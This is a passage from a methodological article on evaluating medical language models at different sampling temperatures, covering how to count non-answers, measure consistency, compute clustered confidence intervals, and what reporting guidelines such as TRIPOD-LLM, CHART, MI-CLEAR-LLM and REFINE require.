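| Accuracy on sure questions | 74% | 79% | 79% |
| All questions: sure and right | 66% | 47% | 48% |
| All questions: sure and wrong | 23% | 13% | 13% |
| All questions: unsure, most frequent answer right | 7% | 25% | 23% |
| All questions: unsure, most frequent answer wrong | 5% | 15% | 16% |

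Accuracy fell by less than three points between T = 0.3 and T = 1.0, while the share of sure questions fell by 27 points. An evaluator who measured only accuracy would have concluded that temperature had little effect.

At T = 1.0, giving the most frequent answer to every question would make about 71% of answers right and 29% wrong. Withholding the unsure answers lowers the answer rate to 61%, with 48% of all questions answered correctly and 13% incorrectly. Per 100 questions, this rule loses 23 correct answers and avoids 16 errors, or about 1.4 correct answers lost per error avoided. A hospital willing to lose three correct answers to avoid one error should accept the rule. The number of correct answers lost may be slightly lower, because Pinhanez and colleagues counted an unsure question as right if the correct option tied for first place.

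Withholding inconsistent answers improves accuracy only if a model's consistent answers are more often correct than its others. At T = 1.0, BioMistral-7B answered 35% of the questions consistently but got only a fifth of those right, compared with 33% accuracy overall. Withholding its inconsistent answers would therefore have removed the ones that were more often correct. One possible cause is a tendency to choose the same letter whatever the question. D'Amario and colleagues found this tendency in ClinicalGPT-base-zh, which chose A for 69 of their 91 questions with one prompt.

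The "sure" label also depends partly on chance. A model that picks the same option with a probability of 90% in each run will pick it in at least nine of ten runs only 74% of the time. The rule takes a lot of computation too, since it needs at least nine runs to label a question "sure".

Non-answers may have affected some of these results. The general model Llama 1 7B was counted as consistent on 16% to 20% of the questions, depending on temperature, but its accuracy on them was zero. Even a model that always chose the same letter should have been right about a fifth of the time. A likely explanation is that unreadable replies counted as matching each other, although Pinhanez and colleagues do not say how they treated them. To prevent this, an evaluator can require at least nine of the ten outputs to give the same readable option.

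The study is otherwise poorly suited to measuring non-answers, because its prompt asked for the letter first and most runs stopped after three tokens, which left little room for them. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B's share of sure questions therefore probably fell more because the model switched options than because it failed to answer.

The figures for Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B are the same in the published conference paper and in a longer version, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), but other rows differ. For example, BioMistral-7B's accuracy on sure questions at T = 1.0 is 0.02 in the longer version and 0.20 in the conference paper, which fits the underlying counts. The conference paper still has at least one error. It lists Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy on sure questions at T = 0.3 as 39%, but the accuracy calculated from its counts is 57%.

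Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on a larger scale in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*. They found that disagreement between runs was more useful for withholding answers than for improving them. They sampled ten answers per question from open-weight models and measured the spread of the answers using entropy, which is zero when all ten match. Majority voting changed accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. The table shows how well the spread identified wrong answers and how much accuracy rose when the models answered only the half of the questions with the least spread.

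| Questions | Chance that a wrong answer has more spread than a right one | Gain in accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (patient records) | 73% | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 69% | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 58% | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (emergency department decisions) | 56% | 4.3 points |

A chance of 50% would mean that the spread is useless for finding errors. The spread worked poorly on the emergency department decisions because the models repeated their wrong answers almost as reliably as their right ones, with average agreement of 79% for wrong answers and 83% for right ones. Hariprasad found an extreme case in Gemma 2, a general model with two billion parameters. For 77 of 200 MedQA questions, it gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings, and no rule based on disagreement can catch such errors.

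Calculating entropy also requires a rule for non-answers. If "no answer" counts as a category, a question that gets no answer in all ten runs has an entropy of zero, so a system that uses low entropy as a sign of reliability would rank that question among its most reliable.

### Free-text replies

When the replies are free text, an evaluator first has to decide what counts as the same answer. Buskila (2026), in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, asked five models 100 questions like those patients ask about illnesses and medicines. Each model answered every question ten times at T = 0.2, in at most six sentences. After removing differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, Buskila measured the share of runs that matched the most frequent wording. The averages ranged from 0.11 to 0.26, depending on the model and the question set. The lowest possible value is 0.10,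 which occurs when all ten replies differ, so the models rarely repeated a reply word for word.

Many different sentences can express the same advice, so identical wording is the wrong test of medical consistency. Small differences in wording also add up over a long reply, as small risks of derailment do. Gemma 3 4B described the clotting disorder afibrinogenemia in ten different ways, but every version called it a rare inherited disease in which the blood has little or no fibrinogen.

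Buskila also compared the replies using BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. Similarity between runs averaged 0.94 to 0.97, and Buskila concludes that the models mostly paraphrased themselves. This is plausible, but BERTScore is a weak test of medical agreement because two runs that differ only in a crucial fact, such as the name of a gene or the size of a dose, could still score highly. On one question set, MedGemma 1.5 4B and GPT-4.1-nano had almost the same average similarity to the reference answers (0.846 and 0.848), but a judge model that checked correctness and safety gave them very different scores (0.45 and 0.73). In one case, MedGemma 1.5 4B named the wrong gene for an inherited bone disease.

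The same weakness could affect other methods that reduce a reply's meaning to numbers. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses such a method at T = 1.0 for questions about H5N1 bird flu. It scores similarity from 0 to 1 and measures how much replies change when the question is reworded.

Non-answers can also inflate similarity scores. A model that wrote "I'm not certain, please ask a pharmacist" in ten slightly different ways would get a very high score. Buskila's prompt told the models to say when they were uncertain, but the study did not count the replies that gave no answer. Evaluators should label non-answers before comparing meanings. They can then extract the key fact from each remaining reply, such as the drug, dose or diagnosis, and check whether it is the same across replies.

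### Separate figures for answering and for the answer

No single rule for non-answers can show both whether a model answers consistently and whether its answers agree. An evaluator should report these separately:

- Agreement on whether to answer is the share of pairs of runs in which both runs answer or neither does.
- Agreement on which answer is the share of pairs with the same option, among pairs in which both runs answer.

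| Results of ten runs | Agreement on whether to answer | Agreement on which answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 A, 7 non-answers | 53% | 100% (3 pairs) |
| 7 A, 3 B | 100% | 53% (45 pairs) |
| 10 non-answers | 100% | No value |

These figures distinguish a model that sometimes declines from one that changes its answer. The number of pairs matters, because 100% agreement based on three pairs is weak evidence of stability. An evaluator who also reports the share of pairs in which both runs answered lets readers work out the score under the strictest rule:

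agreement if non-answers never match = share of pairs in which both runs answer × agreement on which answer

With three As and seven non-answers, both runs answer in 7% of pairs and agree in 100% of those, which gives 7% × 100%, or 7%. If non-answers count as matching each other, the 47% of pairs in which neither run answered are added, and the score is 53% (the percentages are rounded).

*An investigation into the avoidability of adverse drug reactions* dealt with a similar problem. Its reviewers judged whether doctors could have avoided harmful drug reactions, or marked a case "unassessable". The study reports agreement with and without the unassessable cases, and defines "extreme disagreement" as one reviewer giving a verdict where the other calls the case unassessable. The equivalent in a temperature study is a question that a model answers in one run and declines in another.

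Kappa is useful for measuring agreement on whether to answer, because raw agreement is high whenever non-answers are very common. If a model declines at random in 90% of runs, two runs will both answer or both decline 82% of the time, but kappa will be zero. If it always declines the same 90% of questions, kappa will be 1. Kappa therefore shows whether non-answers are tied to particular questions. Larsen's flip rates for refusals are a related measure, since they also ignore which medical option a model would choose.

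Technical errors should be treated differently from other non-answers because they prevent the model from answering. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends kappa to several raters with missing ratings by counting, for each item, only the raters who could have judged it. By that standard, an evaluator can drop a run that a server fault cut short, but should keep a refusal or an incoherent reply.

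The hospital used three greedy runs and ten runs at each higher temperature. Pairwise agreement suits this mix because its expected value does not depend on the number of runs. The expected share of runs with the most frequent result changes with the number of runs, and the minimum possible share is 33% with three runs and 10% with ten.

The evaluator also has to decide how to combine scores across questions. A question with ten answers contributes 45 pairs of answers, while one with three answers contributes three, so pooling all the pairs gives most weight to the questions the model readily answers. Averaging each question's score weights the questions equally but leaves out any with fewer than two answers. At a high temperature those may be the hardest questions, and omitting them could make the model's answers look more stable. To compare temperatures, the evaluator should calculate agreement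 between answers only for questions with at least two answers at every temperature, and report how many questions remain.

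## Reporting non-answers alongside correctness

A reader who disagrees with how a study counted non-answers can redo the calculation only if the study reports the counts. D'Amario and colleagues come close for their greedy runs by listing the percentage of usable responses next to each model's accuracy. MedFound-7B scored 4%, and the usable percentage shows that it answered only 17 of the 91 questions. It got four of those 17 right, or 24%, which is about what guessing would give. For the runs at higher temperatures, they plot the correct answers in several charts but do not print the totals, so a reader must estimate them first.

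### A minimum report for each temperature

The table below is a filled-in report for the forced version of the hospital's test, with 200 questions and ten runs at each of two temperatures. All the numbers are invented. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| | T = 0.7 | T = 1.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs requested | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 1,300 | 1,020 | −280 |
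| Wrong answers | 560 | 480 | −80 |
| Abstentions | 60 | 110 | +50 |
| Refusals | 24 | 40 | +16 |
| Failed outputs | 40 | 320 | +280 |
| Other non-answers | 16 | 30 | +14 |
| Answer rate | 93% (91 to 95) | 75% (71 to 79) | −18 points (−22 to −14) |
| Overall accuracy | 65% (60 to 70) | 51% (46 to 56) | −14 points (−17 to −11) |
| Accuracy when answering | 70% (65 to 75) | 68% (63 to 73) | −2 points (−5 to +1) |
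| Agreement on whether to answer | 91% | 75% | −16 points |
| Agreement on which answer | 82% | 70% | −12 points |

The counts for the six kinds of output add up to the number of outputs requested, so a request that returned nothing is counted in the table as a failed output. Readers can apply other scoring rules to the same counts. For example, giving each non-answer a quarter of a point results in a score of about 67% at T = 0.7 and 57% at T = 1.5.

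For every temperature, the report should also list the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the full prompt, the truncation rules and whether they are applied before or after temperature, any repetition penalty, the length limit, the stop tokens and the seeds. For a model that runs locally, it should add the software version, graphics card and number format. D'Amario and colleagues' appendix gives the sampling settings only for T = 0.6, so readers have to assume that top-k and top-p were the same at 0.3 and 1.0.

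Many readers see only the abstract, which should give the answer rate and both accuracies. Two sentences are enough:

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 lowered the share of outputs with a readable answer from 93% to 75%, mainly because more outputs were incoherent, cut off or contradictory. Accuracy fell from 65% to 51% across all outputs (a drop of 14 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 11 to 17), but only from 70% to 68% among outputs with a readable answer.

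### Why 910 outputs are not 910 observations

At T = 1.0, Meditron3-8B gave an answer in 428 of 910 outputs (47%). The usual formula for independent observations gives a 95% interval of 44% to 50%, which would be right if every question had the same chance of getting an answer. At the other extreme, if the model answered some questions in all ten runs and the rest in none, nine of the ten runs would add no information and the interval would be 37% to 57%.

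The truth is probably between these. If the answer rates of individual questions had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the interval would be 41% to 53%, and the 910 outputs would give an estimate about as precise as 280 independent ones.

An evaluator can get a suitable interval without knowing that standard deviation by resampling whole questions, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

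1. Draw 91 questions at random from the 91, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take all of its outputs at every temperature.
3. Calculate the answer rate, both accuracies, the agreement scores and the changes between temperatures.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each measure is its interval.

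The method keeps all ten outputs with their question, so repeated outputs are not treated as independent evidence. It also works for accuracy when answering, where the numbers of answers and correct answers both vary. If several questions describe the same patient, the evaluator should draw patients instead of questions.

The bootstrap fails when every output has an answer, as with Diabetica-o1 at T = 0.3, because every resample gives 100% and so both ends of the interval are 100%. A common rule of thumb is that if an event never occurs in n independent observations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This puts the upper limit on the non-answer rate at about 0.3% if n is the 910 outputs, or 3.3% if n is the 91 questions. The 3.3% figure is safer, because a new question might be one that the model never answers.

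None of these intervals accounts for a change of prompt or software. Meditron3-8B produced no output with D'Amario and colleagues' second prompt, and resampling with the first prompt would not have predicted that.

### Comparing temperatures on the same questions

Comparing two temperatures question by question gives a narrower interval for the change between them than treating them as tests on unrelated sets of questions. In the invented report, the paired interval for the change in overall accuracy is −17 to −11 points, while the unpaired interval would have been about −21 to −7 points.

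With one run at each temperature, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed between runs. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions at both temperatures, 12 only at the lower one, three only at the higher one and five at neither. If temperature made no difference, the 15 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would have a probability of 3.5%. An ordinary comparison of the total answered at each temperature, 92 and 83, gives 5.4%.

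McNemar's test is unsuitable for ten runs per question, because it would treat 910 pairs of outputs as independent. The evaluator can instead calculate each question's answer rate at both temperatures and take the difference. If temperature had no effect, the two rates for a question could just as well have been the other way round. A program can swap them at random for each question, recalculate the average difference, and repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with an average difference at least as large as the real one. The same procedure works for overall accuracy, but for accuracy when answering it cannot include questions with no answers from the model.

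D'Amario and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare prompts, and added the Stuart–Maxwell test, which checks whether the total for each answer option has changed. The p-value they reported for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, less than 0.0001, is probably an error. According to their published counts, the model chose options A to E 19, 24, 23, 13 and 12 times with one prompt, and 21, 19, 22, 17 and 12 times with the other. These totals are too similar to produce such a low p-value.

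Studies that compare two temperatures on the same questions also need to report paired counts, in a small table showing how many questions got an answer at both temperatures, at only one, or at neither. Diagnostic research suggests that authors seldom report such counts. *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* reviewed 100 studies that compared medical tests, and only nine of them gave a table showing how the results of the two tests combined in the same patients. If a temperature study runs each question several times, a file with every question's counts is better than a summary table.

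### Inconclusive results in diagnostic tests

Medical researchers have long dealt with tests that give no clear result. Calcium in an artery, for example, can make part of a heart scan unreadable. STARD, the main checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, has an item on how researchers handled indeterminate results.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends adding a row for inconclusive results to the usual table of positive and negative results, making it a 3×2 table. Here is an invented example for 200 patients.

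| Test result | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72 | 5 |
| Inconclusive | 20 | 15 |
| Negative | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. If the researchers drop the inconclusive results, sensitivity is 72 / 80, or 90%, and specificity is 80 / 85, or 94%. Under the "intention to diagnose" rule, an inconclusive result counts as a false negative in a patient who has the disease and as a false positive in one who doesn't. Sensitivity is then 72 / 100, or 72%, and specificity is 80 / 100, or 80%.

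Dropping inconclusive results can never lower either figure, because it removes patients from the denominator but no correct results from the numerator. The resulting figures describe only the patients the test could classify. Those patients are often easier to classify, so the figures may not apply to new patients.

The rule also applies to technical failures. *Diagnostic accuracy of percutaneous transthoracic needle biopsy among peripheral pulmonary lesions* counted lung biopsy samples with too little tissue as errors. At least one study has used the rule for a language model. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* compared ChatGPT with established methods on 300 masses, 155 of them malignant. Its main analysis treated ChatGPT's inconclusive replies as misclassifications, and a second analysis left them out. The study handled inconclusive results from the Simple Rules, a set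 of ultrasound criteria that cannot classify every mass, in the same way, so both methods were scored alike.

For a multiple-choice test, intention to diagnose is equivalent to overall accuracy. Sensitivity under the rule is calculated the same way, by multiplying sensitivity among conclusive results by the share of results that are conclusive, here 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. In both settings, the missing results are unlikely to be a random sample, and a clinician who gets no result still has to decide what to do.

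The comparison with diagnostic tests is weaker for the causes of missing results. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, describes a proposal to keep "valid" inconclusive results in the main table and put "invalid" ones in a separate table. Valid ones come from tests that worked but gave a borderline reading, much like abstentions, while invalid ones come from tests that went wrong, much like failed outputs. Refusals on policy grounds have no obvious counterpart in diagnostic testing. In a temperature study, failed outputs also belong in the main table, because the temperature may have caused them.

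A patient either has the disease or does not, even when the test is inconclusive, but an exam question may have no correct option. Abstaining is then the right response and should not count as an error. Failed outputs can also be harder to notice than a tissue sample that is too small.

Rerunning a model is also easier than repeating a biopsy, because a second output may cost less than a cent and doesn't put the patient through another procedure. Researchers may therefore be tempted to rerun a model until it answers. A study that does this should report the result of the first attempt as well as the last.

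### What guidelines for language models ask for

Four guidelines for medical studies of language models cover temperature or repeated runs to some degree, but none has an item that names abstentions or refusals.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers everything from building a model to using it in a hospital. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, which is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) updates MI-CLEAR-LLM, which focuses on tests of accuracy. The newest of the four, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* by Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), has 44 items.

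| Guideline | Temperature | Repeated runs | Closest items to non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Yes, with seed, length limit and penalties (6c) | "consistency of outputs" (6c) | Reasons for "omitting any data" (5e); initial and processed output (6d) |
| CHART | Not named; "parameters" of new or adapted models (4c) | "any evaluation of reproducibility" (9a) | All responses (6d); how wrong responses differ from the reference (10b) |
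| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Yes | Number of attempts, how authors combined them and why, reliability | None |
| REFINE | Yes, with top-k, top-p, length limit, penalties and seed (3.1) | Number of attempts (3.2); variation between repeated outputs (5.6) | "any rejection filters" (3.3); failure analysis (5.5) |

Item 7a of TRIPOD-LLM covers the consistency of outputs and the types of error, but it applies only to tasks such as long-form answers, summaries and translation. Gallifant and colleagues class multiple-choice questions as classification, which is not one of those tasks, so a multiple-choice study could follow the guideline without reporting what kinds of error the model made. Item 5e covers omitted data, but it appears under training and test data, so researchers may not realise that it could cover discarded replies.

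CHART does the most to let outsiders count non-answers, because authors who publish every response also publish the ones without an answer. Its explanatory paper, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), includes a scoring rule for them in an invented example, where the researchers mark responses "that did not provide a clinical decision" as incorrect. The rule is only an illustration, so authors who drop such responses would not violate any item. The same example gives a temperature of 0.8 for GPT-4o but says the researchers used the ChatGPT website. Park and colleagues note that such websites usually offer little or no control over temperature, so researchers who reported both details in a real study would need to explain how they set the value.

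MI-CLEAR-LLM's reporting requirements are strongest for repeated runs. Researchers must report how they combined several replies into one result, such as by majority vote or averaging. One method that Park and colleagues list counts a question as correct if any attempt is correct. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of runs and no answer in the other 70%, this method scores it as correct 83% of the time over five attempts. This hides most of the non-answers. It can also make a high temperature look good, because more varied replies have more chances to include the right one. Researchers can meet the requirement just by naming the method, so readers still have to recognise the problem themselves.

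REFINE comes closest to filling the gap. A rule that discards refusals is a rejection filter, and item 5.5 lists "formatting issue" and "omission rate" as examples of what a failure analysis might cover. But REFINE does not specify whether discarded outputs stay in the denominator. One extra item would fix this: "For each setting, report the number of outputs requested, the number without a usable answer (broken down by type), and how the analysis counted them."

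### How often studies comply

Most studies have not reported even basic settings. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published between November 2022 and December 2024. Only 56 (22.8%) gave the number of attempts per question. The abstract and main table report that 16.7% gave temperature or any related setting, but one sentence in the text gives the figure as 13.8%.

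Of the 246 studies, 51 ran questions more than once. Of these, 42 explained how they combined the results, but only 28, about 11% of all the studies, analysed how well the replies agreed. Statistical comparisons were also weak, since only 15 of the 82 studies that compared three or more models or human readers adjusted their p-values for the number of comparisons.

Suh and colleagues also compared studies from before and after 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online. The share reporting the number of attempts fell from 27.4% to 18.0%, and the share reporting temperature or a related setting rose from 13.7% to 19.4%. Neither change was statistically significant. This is weak evidence on whether guidelines work, because the later group covers only about five months and many of its studies were probably finished before the guideline existed.

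A smaller, more recent review, *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, had similar results. Of its eight studies, two reported model parameters and one cited a reporting guideline for language models. Neither review counted how many studies reported non-answers, and no audit appears to have done so.

Experience with STARD suggests that a new checklist item would not be enough. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 diagnostic studies published in *European Radiology* in 2015 and 2019, more than a decade after the first version of STARD. Fewer than 20% reported how they had handled indeterminate results, although the checklist has an item on this. Journals might get further by requiring the table of counts itself, since an editor can quickly check that it is there and adds up.

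### Warning signs for readers

- The number of scored outputs is smaller than questions × runs. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of Generative AI Tools in Understanding Medical Papers*, restrictions in one model, Claude v1, led the researchers to exclude six of 39 papers. With 15 questions per paper and ten runs per question, that is 900 missing outputs for a single model.
- Accuracy stays level or rises with temperature, but the study gives no answer rate.
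- The denominator changes between temperatures or models.
- The researchers repeated failed requests but do not say how often, or which failures qualified.
- The study attributes non-answers to caution, but uses one label for abstentions and garbled text.
- A question counts as correct if any run got it right.
- The confidence interval is very narrow for the number of questions. With 91 questions and an accuracy near 50%, an interval of three points either way usually means that someone treated repeated runs as new questions.
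- The highest temperatures disappear between the pilot and the results.
- The study gives a temperature but no truncation settings, or gives a temperature for a chatbot website that offers no such control.
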